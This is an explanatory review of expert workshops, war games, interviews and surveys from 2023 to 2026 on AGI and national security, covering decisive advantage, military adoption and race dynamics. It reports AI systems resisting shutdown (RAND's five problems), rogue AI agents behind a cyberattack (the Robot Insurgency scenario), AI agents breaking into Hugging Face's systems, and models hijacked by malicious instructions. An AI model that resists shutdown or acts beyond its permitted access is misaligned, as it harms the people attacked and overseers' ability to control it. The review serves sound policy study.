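# What expert meetings on AGI and national security have agreed and disagreed about, 2023 to 2026

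## What the meetings were and how to read agreement in their reports

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work. Since 2023, think tanks, universities, government laboratories and AI companies have brought defence specialists and AI researchers together to work out how such a system would affect military power. They have held workshops, simulated crises, interviewed senior officials and sent out questionnaires, then published reports of what they heard.

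The groups met because of a disagreement about how fast AI will change military power. Many defence analysts expect the change to be slow, since an armed force has to buy a system, train people on it and rewrite its doctrine (its settled way of fighting) before the system makes much difference in war. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told interviewers from OpenAI that AI's military effect depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared AI to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. The interviewers, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, write in *AI and International Security* (2026) that they often heard the same point. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* estimates that the delay lasts years, long enough to make a narrow lead in models almost useless to a military.

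Many researchers who study AI risk think the change could come within months of AGI. They reason that if AI systems can design and improve AI systems, each generation helps to build the next one sooner, and a rival a few months behind may be far behind in capability. Pruet and colleagues cite two widely read texts, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, for the claim that even a small early lead could become decisive. Five people wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The three who had worked on *AI 2027* expect progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AIs automate AI research. The other two, who had earlier published *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual, year-on-year improvement.

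Both camps could be right about their own subject. An army might need ten years to adopt a tool while the tool's maker develops several new generations of it in a single year. The important question is then whether the laboratory's lead makes any difference before the army catches up. That depends on how fast armed forces can adopt AI, how far computing power limits progress, and whether a lead in software alone could decide a contest between great powers.

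### Terms, and the two meanings of "diffusion"

AGI has no settled definition, and choosing one can mean accepting part of an argument. Oliver Stephenson's briefing paper for a Washington meeting, printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), defines AGI as systems able to do the broad majority of economically valuable cognitive tasks, including AI research and development, at least as well as a skilled human. Anyone who accepts that AGI must include AI research and development has already partly accepted the fast view. In *Infinite Potential*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) note that some definitions depend instead on how rapidly a system could reach superhuman ability. A system well beyond human ability across all domains is usually called artificial superintelligence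 (ASI).

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. The compute bottleneck is the claim that AI progress cannot speed up much unless compute grows too. One speaker at the Washington meeting accepted this bottleneck but dismissed every other constraint, picturing AGI as "millions of programmers" limited only by compute.

A first-mover advantage is any benefit, even a brief one, that a state gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. A decisive advantage is a lead so large and lasting that rivals can no longer resist or catch up. Writers often confuse the two. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute the pressure to race to a belief in an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage", which is a decisive advantage by the definition above. A software-only advantage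 is a military lead that comes from better AI models, cyber tools or planning, without new weapons or larger forces. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it, and they cannot readily stop it.

"Diffusion" causes the most confusion. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses the word for military units starting to use tools that are already available. Pruet and colleagues use it for the way a leader's advantage erodes when others acquire the same capability. Slow diffusion in Steckler's sense is bad for the country with the best models, because it gets little from them for years, but in the other sense it helps that country keep its lead for longer. The Federation of American Scientists also uses the word in a civilian sense, for China's "AI Plus" policy of putting AI into manufacturing,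 healthcare and other industries.

Using two separate terms avoids this problem. Adoption speed is how fast an armed force gets an available AI capability into use in its units. The spread of frontier capability is how many states or firms can build the most advanced systems.

### Four kinds of convening

Here, "convening" means a workshop, exercise, interview series or survey that gathers expert views and publishes a report. The format limits what anyone can learn from a convening.

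Workshops have been the most common way to bring the two communities together. *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) reports on a two-day workshop in January 2024, for which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, gathered over 50 people from policy, military, academic and technical fields. The Centre for International Governance Innovation's *AI National Security Scenarios* covers a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which that Canadian think tank and Canada's Privy Council Office hosted for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry people. The Federation of American Scientists brought about 80 people to the US Capitol in September 2025. Workshops show readers which arguments people made and which objections they met, but not how many people held each view. "Several speakers"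 could mean three or fifteen, and "broadly agreed" is a note-taker's estimate.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion game in which participants play officials responding to a scripted crisis. In the RAND series that Smith and colleagues describe, 10 to 16 people play members of a US National Security Council committee for two hours. An expert briefs them on the crisis, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads them towards a recommendation for the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. RAND sets the scenario 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume a world otherwise much like the present. Afterwards, its analysts review the notes to identify the issues on which decisions depended.

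The results record players' choices under a given premise. In the scenario called Robot Insurgency, uncontrolled AI agents turn out to be behind a huge cyberattack because the research team had decided to explore loss of control. Any worry players then express about rogue agents is not evidence of how likely such agents are. Girven, writing for the RAND team, gives the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Across the four runs of Robot Insurgency, current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts. The games are therefore weaker evidence of how a real committee would behave than the role-play suggests.

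An interview series lets each person explain their reasoning in full, and the people OpenAI interviewed had long experience of trying to change large organisations. Their reasons are the valuable part of the paper. But interviewees do not respond to each other, and the interviewer, which in this case also sells the technology, chooses the questions and the quotations. The most informative statement in the paper may be that no interviewee claimed to be confident of predicting how this will go, because it covers all of them.

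Only a survey shows how opinion is distributed, including the disagreement that "broadly agreed" can hide. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87 percent of them current or former US government staff. Its report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), gives the spread of answers as well as the median. On one question about loss of control, the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Surveys also go out of date quickly. This one collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and at the report's launch Tkeshelashvili warned that respondents had answered before OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

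Organisers generally choose participants for their position, expertise or connections, so even a large group leans towards people already interested in AI. The Ottawa and Washington meetings ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard without saying who said it, and the survey team kept responses confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many people took part in more than one of these exercises.

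### When agreement counts

This report therefore counts a point as recurring agreement only when at least three meetings, with different organisers and different participants, report it as the participants' own view. Three is a judgement call. With two, a shared funder or guest list could produce an apparent consensus, and a much higher number would be hard to reach in a small field. Points that meet this threshold can still be wrong, since three groups can make the same mistake. A group's silence on a point does not count as dissent, because many groups never considered the question.

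A scenario's premise does not count as agreement. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which shares its main title with the other reports in its RAND series, describes an exercise called Two Moonshots. The exercise opens with intelligence that China has launched a US$200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. RAND wrote that programme into the script, so it is not evidence of Beijing's plans.

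Repeated runs of one exercise do not count separately either. RAND has reported six runs of Two Moonshots, four of Robot Insurgency and ten of a pandemic scenario, and it organised all 20 sessions. The pandemic runs had 119 participants and are reported in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years, all of them sessions of one exercise, Intelligence Rising. Repeated runs do help show whether a reaction depends on who is in the room.

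Essays and proposals are another separate category. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning polarised debates into concrete strategies. Five people wrote it, and no meeting has adopted it.

An organiser's recommendations are the hardest to separate out, because they often sit in the same paragraph as the participants' opinions. The Washington report makes a good test, since the Federation of American Scientists marks its policy options as its own and adds that they "do not imply endorsement by any individual participant". (Its opening page describes a June roundtable on AI and biology, apparently carried over from a sister report; the findings come from the September forum.)

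| Takeaway from the Washington meeting | Where it comes from | Counts towards the three? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI includes the ability to do AI research | Premise, in the briefing paper | No |
| More capable and autonomous AI could pose serious security risks, even if timelines are uncertain | Participants, who "broadly agreed" | Yes |
| US–China competition is not a simple, symmetric race to AGI | Participants | Yes |
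| A centralised "Manhattan Project" for AGI would be infeasible and might backfire | Participants | Yes |
| Government should take "no-regrets" steps, useful on any timeline | Participants, in answer to a question that already used the phrase | With caution |
| Government could set up a coordination hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center | Organiser's option, which participants had discussed | No |

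The last two rows are harder to read as agreement. The organisers convened the forum partly to ask what "no-regrets" actions Washington could take, and then reported strong convergence on the importance of "no-regrets" actions. Participants did accept that framing, but they had little occasion to reject it. Several speakers gave more specific advice, such as writing contingency plans before a crisis, which is better evidence of what they thought. Participants also discussed the hub's potential value, but that doesn't mean they supported it, and the report gives no count of those who did.

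### How independent the organisers are

The rule depends on different organisers being separate sources, which is only partly true. RAND and Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, jointly commissioned and edited *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Its editors included Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose theory of military adoption Steckler relies on. RAND experts also attended the Washington meeting, as did experts from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published Steckler's paper. Mitre then gave the keynote when the Institute for Security and Technology launched its survey. Two of that survey's four authors came from the Forecasting Research Institute.

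The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported both the Washington meeting and the survey as a partner. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads its work on AI and national security, wrote a briefing paper for the same Federation of American Scientists project and spoke at the survey's launch. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is another recurring figure. He gave OpenAI an interview and co-wrote the survey's foreword, and Steckler quotes him on military culture.

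None of this is improper, and some of it is unavoidable in a specialist field. RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings, and the Institute for Security and Technology gives a similar assurance about its supporters. But these assurances cover only conclusions, and a funder can still shape a field by choosing which questions to fund.

RAND, the Washington meeting and the survey are connected, because the Future of Life Institute backed two of the three and RAND people appeared at events for both. A point shared by all three would technically pass the test, but it would deserve more confidence if it also came up at Livermore, or in Ottawa, where a Canadian government office was a co-host.

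## 2023 and 2024: defence workshops and AI race games start from different assumptions

In 2023 and 2024, defence specialists and AI researchers sometimes attended the same meetings, but organisers usually set them a problem from only one of the two fields. Participants in defence meetings discussed how the AI of the time might affect crises, weapons and alliances. People who studied AGI assumed that it, or something close to it, would arrive, and asked who would build it and how everyone else would react.

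### Confidence-building measures for the models of 2023

A confidence-building measure is a step that makes a state's behaviour more predictable to its rivals. Governments used many during the Cold War, including direct telephone lines, exchanges of data on troop movements, and invitations to watch a military exercise that might otherwise look like a threat. Such measures are often voluntary, so governments can agree on, change or drop them more easily than a treaty.

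Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, report on a workshop that tried to carry the idea over to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted it for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants identified seven measures:

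- crisis hotlines
- sharing reports of incidents
- model and system cards, which document what a system is for, where it fails and what testers found
- marking AI-generated content so that others can trace its origin
- joint red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses
- tabletop exercises
- sharing datasets and evaluations

They worried about several dangers, including the spread of unconventional weapons and human rights abuses, but the risk of accidental escalation shaped most of these measures. Shoker and colleagues illustrate that risk with Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 civilians. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby American ship correctly concluded that it was a civilian flight, but he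 trusted Aegis over his own judgement and said nothing. Aegis later corrected the identification, but the Vincennes crew kept relying on the original one. Foundation models might contribute to a similar mistake by producing a false but plausible intelligence summary, or a deepfake of a leader, that reaches someone during a crisis.

The participants recognised that their measures could easily fail. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused to take a hotline call from the US defence secretary. Participants could not settle which events a state would have to report as an "incident", or why it would report them honestly. System cards have a similar weakness, because outsiders often cannot check them and an adversary might have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do.

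Shoker and colleagues also doubted that governments could prevent misuse by restricting chips, because better algorithms, fine-tuning and open-source models would give people other routes to capable AI. They left out cyber risks because they thought lawyers, NATO and a United Nations expert group had already done enough work on them to justify a separate forum. That choice looks odd given that players in the AI race games of the same period used cyber operations more than almost anything else.

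An AI company co-hosted this workshop, and staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face helped write the proceedings. Since private firms build most foundation models, the participants thought that companies would have to carry out many of the measures. But they treated the companies as helpers in managing trouble between states, not as powers with ambitions of their own.

### Livermore: fast progress, slow military use

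The Livermore workshop of January 2024 had a broader subject, covering both what AI could do for national security and what competition over it would look like. Participants accepted that AI was advancing quickly. One panel thought rapid growth might continue into the 2030s before slowing, by which time AI would be vastly more powerful. But Buchanan and colleagues never use the term AGI in their summary, and they do not discuss AI systems that improve AI systems. The strongest prediction the panellists agreed on was that AI would become a general-purpose technology used almost everywhere, sooner than people had first expected.

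Participants were much more cautious about military use, and thought it too early to name immediate uses for large language models in national security missions. The models still made things up, and an adversary could corrupt their training data or hijack them with malicious instructions. Buchanan and colleagues expected these faults to keep the US government from building such models into its missions. Participants saw more promise in using them for scientific research and for low-risk jobs such as collating sensor data, predicting maintenance needs and managing logistics.

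Better models would not have removed most of the other obstacles participants listed. An armed force needs operators and people to train, organise and direct them. It also has to test algorithms against its own data, and targeting data was scarce. Participants thought Russia had usually been good at thinking up new capabilities but bad at integrating them into operations, and that the United States shared many of its difficulties with AI. China could order adoption from the top, quickly and at scale, but all three countries were still struggling to use AI effectively for national security. Classification and regulatory rules made it hard for most allies to join Replicator, the Pentagon's programme to field autonomous vehicles. Later meetings developed remarks like these into a full argument that adoption would be slow.

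The panellists estimated that compute was doubling every three and a half months, which is more than tenfold growth a year, and saw no sign of slowing. But they also expected trouble, because chip features were nearing the smallest size that manufacturers could make and because training already required so much energy and money (GPT-4 had reportedly cost US$100 million). Further progress might therefore depend on making models more efficient. This is a mild version of the compute bottleneck, and it leaves open whether AI systems could find those efficiencies themselves, a question that became important later.

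Because of the high cost, panellists concluded that some nations and a handful of companies would probably keep control of the most advanced models. They thought this control would be less valuable than it sounds, because open-source models would let others follow quickly and a country that came second could get many of the benefits at a fraction of the price. Panellists pointed to Iran's drone exports, Turkey's uncrewed aircraft and North Korea's cloning of Windows software in the early 2000s. These examples show that a state can copy a mature technology cheaply. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because the panellists themselves said the price of entry was rising.

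The workshop's advice on competition followed from this. Buchanan and colleagues write that talk of winning or losing "may confuse more than clarify", and that trying to monopolise AI would be futile and would undermine responsible use. They expect lasting advantages to come from setting international standards. But participants thought Beijing was aiming for a clear and decisive advantage.

A panel on nuclear weapons was also fairly calm. Its members saw little risk to stability from AI in nuclear command systems, none of which let AI launch a weapon. They worried more that AI might help one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces before they could be used, but they expected AI to help hide those forces too, for instance with decoys that imitate the sound of a submarine.

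### What 48 teams did with an AI weapon

Researchers at Stanford University asked more narrowly what officials would do with an AI weapon during a crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with 214 players in 48 teams, drawn from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government. The researchers ran it mainly to compare people with language models. The models matched the human teams on about half of the 21 possible actions and were sometimes more aggressive on the rest.

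The scenario is set in 2026. A US aircraft carrier and its escorts are near the Taiwan Strait, Chinese militia boats are crowding them, and militia members have shot at an American helicopter. Players act as deputy cabinet officials who advise the president. Their priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. The fleet also has a new AI defence system that has never been used in a crisis. It can choose targets and leave the firing to a human, or choose targets and fire by itself. According to the briefing, full autonomy improves combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 percent.

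In the first move, each team recommends when the ships may fire and how much the AI may decide. The researchers randomly assigned the teams different briefings. Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in tests, and others read 95 to 99 percent. Some had a crew with basic, largely computer-based training, while others had a crew trained in conditions much like the crisis.

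The second move begins three days later. The president has authorised the system, regardless of what the team advised, and it has fired on militia boats, causing heavy Chinese casualties. Teams learn either that Beijing is moving to control the sea and air around Taiwan, or that it is angry but has pulled its boats back and called for calm. They choose from a list of responses ranging from diplomacy to invasion.

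China's posture had a statistically significant effect on what the human teams chose, but the AI system's accuracy and the crew's training did not. The game could easily have missed a modest effect, because an even split would have put only about 24 teams on each side of a comparison. Still, the experts' choices did not differ measurably between a system that misjudges up to 30 percent of threats and one that misjudges at most 5 percent. If real officials behave the same way, a more accurate model will not by itself change the orders they give.

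Teams that were aggressive in the first move were aggressive in the second with a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.65 for teams that had first tried to calm things down. The second figure makes those teams look more warlike than they were, because Lamparth and colleagues count only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory in the second move, so even gathering foreign intelligence counts as aggressive. They call the classification subjective and use it only to compare groups of players.

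The AI in this game is a component on a ship, and its malfunction matters more than anything else it does. No one plays the company that built it. The game closely resembles the 2023 workshop in this respect, because both sets of organisers were interested in whether officials could control an imperfect system and explain its failures to an adversary.

### Intelligence Rising: a race to transformative AI

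Intelligence Rising started as an unstructured role-play among researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, who turned it into a tabletop game in 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on almost 200 hours of play from the 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players form four teams, two representing the governments of the United States and China and two representing technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn stands for two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to its plans without knowing what the others have decided. Each team has two policy actions per turn, which can be almost anything, from recruiting a rival's researchers to signing a treaty or blockading Taiwan. The designers set the limit at two to make attention scarce. Each team also decides where to put its AI research effort, and it can keep its actions or its research secret.

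The facilitator then resolves all the plans at once, using judgement, dice and the four resources that each team holds: soft power, hard power, cyber power and a budget. An American presidential election takes place every second turn, and the facilitator also settles it with dice after taking events into account.

Technology advances along a fixed "tree". Basic research at one level opens the next and makes new applications possible. Applications can cause harms, which players can address or ignore. In the online version, the tree has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The designers call the fourth level radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Players can reach it as AGI, which in the game means an agent that pursues goals,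 or as a comprehensive set of AI services. A team that deploys such a system rolls to determine whether it is safe. If more than one team deploys and any of the systems proves unsafe, the story ends badly.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no separate stage at which an armed force adopts a new system. An autonomous weapon is a capability on the tree, so the delay that mattered most to the Livermore participants is largely missing.

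#### What kept happening

When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it as the end of the game approached. In almost every game, when a team was about to deploy, the facilitator explicitly offered it the chance to wait. No team chose to wait because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players knew a lot about AI risk.

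Often more than one team won the race by reaching the last level on the final turn. Espionage helped close the gaps between teams. Players very commonly stole model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) or the secrets of a rival's algorithms, and the victims often found out too late. Cyber power was often decisive late in the game, and occasionally it gave one side such a large advantage that the game ended before anyone had built transformative AI.

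That is the closest thing in these two years to a software-only advantage deciding a contest between great powers. It is weak evidence that this could happen in a real war, because the facilitator resolved cyber operations using dice and a cyber-power score, and nobody had to explain how an attack on computers would stop ships or missiles.

Companies usually sided with their own governments, so the four teams tended to become two blocs. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to keep it from finishing. Military force mattered less before that point, except around Taiwan. In about a third of the more recent games, China acted there mainly to get chips, and its forces seized the chipmaker TSMC's factories. Losing those chips set American companies back significantly but did not stop AI progress. Compute became so important to players that the designers added a rule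 to model it, at a participant's request.

In the games, treaties to slow or share AI development were rare, and usually at least one party cheated. The best endings followed early recognition of the problem, years of building trust, and agreements that outsiders could verify. Pausing before AGI also tended to help, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede this is perhaps less realistic.

Facilitating the game left Gruetzemacher and colleagues more worried about war. They think transformative AI is likely to give the first state that acquires it a decisive strategic advantage, or at least to look as though it will. In the game, the appearance of such an advantage was enough to prompt attacks, because a government that believes it is about to lose its independence may strike even if it is wrong. They now regard a prior agreement that protects each side's autonomy as critical. They have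 also become more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that Western states keep their autonomy.

#### How much the game can show

Some of these results followed from the rules. The designers made technology advance faster than their own median estimates, partly to make players take rapid progress seriously and partly to keep the political world recognisable. They later found the faster pace surprisingly close to real events, but they made this comparison themselves, and it runs only to 2024. It covers the lower levels of the tree and cannot confirm the last level.

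The game's designers also set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Players on government teams were slow and reactive, and in one example a ten-point measure of global stability fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The finding that governments lag therefore results partly from the game's design. The teams' refusal to delay deployment is more informative, because the rules allowed a delay and the facilitator suggested one.

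Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. The facilitators also regularly swapped notes, so their observations are not independent. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also admit that they modelled large companies and largely missed the start-ups that later led the field.

The players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Others were for AI companies, think tanks, student groups and university courses, and the paper's breakdown has no category for governments or armed forces. Players playing China often behaved more predictably, and took safety more seriously, than those playing the United States. Because most players were Western, this is better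 evidence of how Westerners imagine the Chinese government than of how it would act.

### The Foresight workshop and a world with several AGIs

In most of the games, players raced towards a single finishing line. According to the Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024), sixty specialists in cryptography, security and AI met in San Francisco on 14 and 15 May 2024 to discuss a "multipolar" world, where several AGI systems belonging to different companies or states exist side by side, and how to make it safe and beneficial. The participant list includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, but no one from an armed force or a government department.

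Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, gave the clearest comparison of the two futures. She argued that a single leading power would make one set of rules more likely, while several powers would each write their own and increase the need for international bodies to coordinate them. She saw some benefits in having several powers, including more varied defences and perhaps faster innovation, but also a danger of an arms race or a collapse in safety standards.

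Another speaker, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, argued that governments would find it easier to control AI chips, which come from a limited supply chain, than software, which spreads easily. He wanted states to agree on rules and enforce them partly through the hardware, much as an owner can remotely disable a stolen iPhone. This is nearly the opposite of the view at the 2023 workshop. The two views are partly compatible, because Shoker and colleagues were considering the misuse of models that were already widely available, while Aguirre was considering who would be able to develop and deploy the powerful ones.

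Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic, discussed the theft of model weights, which had often upset games of Intelligence Rising. Model weights are so large that a thief needs time to copy them, and stealing a small part is little use. A company can therefore make theft harder by limiting how fast data can leave its computers.

One working group proposed an international body modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The riskiest AI systems would run only at a shared computing centre in a politically neutral place, similar to the physics laboratory CERN. The group had no answer on who would pay for it or how such a body could govern military AI. For a defence ministry, the lack of an answer on military AI is probably fatal to the plan as it stood. The Foresight Institute published summaries of talks and short project proposals, none of which works through a multipolar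 scenario step by step. The workshop shows which future its participants thought worth preparing for, but it did not test how states would behave in that future.

### What each side took for granted

| | Defence meetings and crisis game | AGI games and workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Models improve fast, but data, training and trust hold up military use | AI reaches a transformative level within a few two-year turns, or has already reached AGI when the discussion begins |
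| Who acts | States decide; companies supply technology and help to manage risk | Companies build the decisive systems, and states try to steer, join or stop them |
| What a lead is worth | An edge that rivals can often copy cheaply | Possibly lasting dominance, which gives rivals a reason to attack |

The Livermore panellists, like the designers of Intelligence Rising, expected rapid AI progress. But the panellists left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected to happen soon. The game's designers left out most of the work of turning a new capability into something soldiers use. Each group had omitted or simplified the process that the other thought most important, so neither had tested whether a research lead could make up for slow military adoption.

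The defence meetings and the race game Intelligence Rising differed less over which actors matter than their choice of actors suggests. Companies make up half the game's teams, but most of them drifted into national blocs, and the state's armed forces still mattered at the end. The American version was unusual in that, when the US government formed a partnership with a company, the company typically kept the final decision on deploying transformative AI while the state protected the company. None of the defence meetings considered that arrangement. The game had no teams for Russia or for America's allies, which took up much of the discussion at Livermore.

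The two sides disagreed most about the value of a lead, although the games' results partly support the defence view. Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared a decisive advantage, but their players often finished together because secrets leaked. Livermore's panellists had also expected followers to catch up, mainly through open-source models. Until that happened, the panellists saw a short lead as a temporary commercial or military advantage, whereas in the game a lead of one turn could be enough to start a war. The main dispute of 2025 became whether the first state with AGI could make such a lead permanent.

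Buchanan et al. and Gruetzemacher et al. already agreed that only a few companies and countries could afford the most advanced models, in large part because of the cost of compute. This is not yet a recurring agreement among expert meetings, because the Livermore panellists reached the conclusion themselves, while in Intelligence Rising it came from the facilitators.

The need for international coordination does meet the threshold of three, because participants at three meetings with different organisers called for it. Those at the 2023 workshop meant hotlines and incident reports, those at Livermore meant shared norms and standards, and those at the Foresight meeting meant an international agency with its own computers. A government could therefore agree that coordination is needed and still reject all three proposals.

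## 2025: would the first state with AGI gain a decisive advantage?

By 2024, AI researchers were arguing about whether AGI would make one state dominant. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence "will have a decisive military advantage". Defence specialists took up the question in 2025, and many of them doubted the claim but disagreed about what was wrong with it.

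### RAND's five problems

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on five problems that AGI would pose for national security. Mitre presented them to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the US Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans. He did not predict such an announcement, but he thought AGI was plausible enough to plan for.

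The problem that attracted most attention was the "wonder weapon", a decisive capability that appears suddenly. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can be launched. The cyber version is less decisive than the name suggests, because the enemy might still have its army, navy and nuclear missiles. Mitre thinks such a weapon could upset the military balance in important regions, create risks of proliferation and speed up the race.

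Mitre also described a slower change, in which AGI shifts the sources of national power. He drew on Michael Horowitz's research into military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. AGI could change the balance between hiding and finding, between precision and mass, or between central and decentralised command as several armed forces adopted it at scale. For example, if AI made submarines easy to track, a navy that had spent decades on stealth would lose much of its investment, regardless of who had built the AI first.

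A government would prepare differently for these two problems. A wonder weapon might leave very little warning, so the government would need to know what rival laboratories could do, search for such weapons itself and write contingency plans. A systemic shift would probably take years and favour the country best at buying equipment, training people and reorganising its forces. In the video RAND published with the testimony, Mitre recommended looking for possible routes to a wonder weapon, letting military operators experiment with AI on adequate computers and networks, and planning for surprises such as a Chinese breakthrough.

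The remaining problems are nonexperts who use AGI as a "malicious mentor" to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act on their own and resist shutdown, and the instability that a race creates. In June, Mitre told SMA, which runs a speaker series for defence analysts, that progress on one problem may make another worse. For example, giving a powerful model to many military units would speed up adoption but also give thieves more places to steal it from.

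Mitre's claims became stronger as others repeated them. The Washington Times (2025) opened its report on the hearing with a warning to prepare for wonder weapons, which Mitre had said only "might" emerge. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of the June talk, says a nation could gain a decisive strategic advantage by adopting AGI first. In his testimony, Mitre had said only that states better placed to manage the shift could have "greatly expanded influence". The summary does caution that no wonder weapon existed yet.

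### Four premises of a decisive advantage

A lead in AGI becomes a decisive advantage only if all of these are true:

- One state gets far enough ahead in AI.
- It quickly turns that lead into a weapon.
- Its rivals cannot find a countermeasure in time.
- It is willing to use the weapon, or can make a believable threat to use it.

#### A large enough lead

People who expect a large lead usually expect AI to automate AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that even a tenfold speed-up could condense a decade of AI development into a year. A laboratory that reached that speed six months before its rival would make what used to be five years of progress before its rival sped up too. This assumes that research can speed up that much without a matching increase in compute, which is disputed.

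Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that a lead would be so clear-cut. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields well before others, so neither side would face an opponent that was ahead in everything. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote a paper in the RAND and Perry World House volume, thinks AI will advance quickly but doubts that the leader can keep its work secret. He cites RAND's finding that frontier companies are years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state hackers. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running AI systems.

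Brundage's objection is better supported than Mazarr's because it starts from an existing weakness, while Mazarr's depends on a forecast that progress will be gradual. But a stolen model goes out of date, and it would do so much sooner if the leader's research had sped up tenfold. The rival would then have to go on stealing models to keep up.

#### Rapid conversion into a weapon

Cyber operations are the best case for turning AGI into a military advantage quickly, because new software does not need a factory. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, generally doubts that AGI would give a state a decisive advantage, but he accepts in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that cyber conflict is where AGI could most plausibly outperform humans by a wide margin. This was mostly speculation in 2025, and the cyber incidents of 2026 are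 a better test of it.

Turning AGI into an advantage would be harder in other areas. Mazarr points out that scientists have to validate discoveries and manufacturers have to produce goods, which he expects to take years in many fields. Weisiger adds that well-matched armies destroy each other's equipment so quickly that AGI-directed forces would need constant replacements, so the rate of resupply would limit what better planning could achieve. He also expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy would look for, because otherwise impressive AI systems still make basic errors.

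#### No countermeasure in time

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Weisiger's account of war in general gives reasons to doubt that a modern great power would be so helpless. He argues that armies learn to be unpredictable, which limits what intelligence can do. In rock-paper-scissors, even a perfect player wins only a third of the rounds, on average, against someone who chooses at random. War is less evenly balanced, but Weisiger's general point holds, and an AGI that found the best available strategy could still lose.

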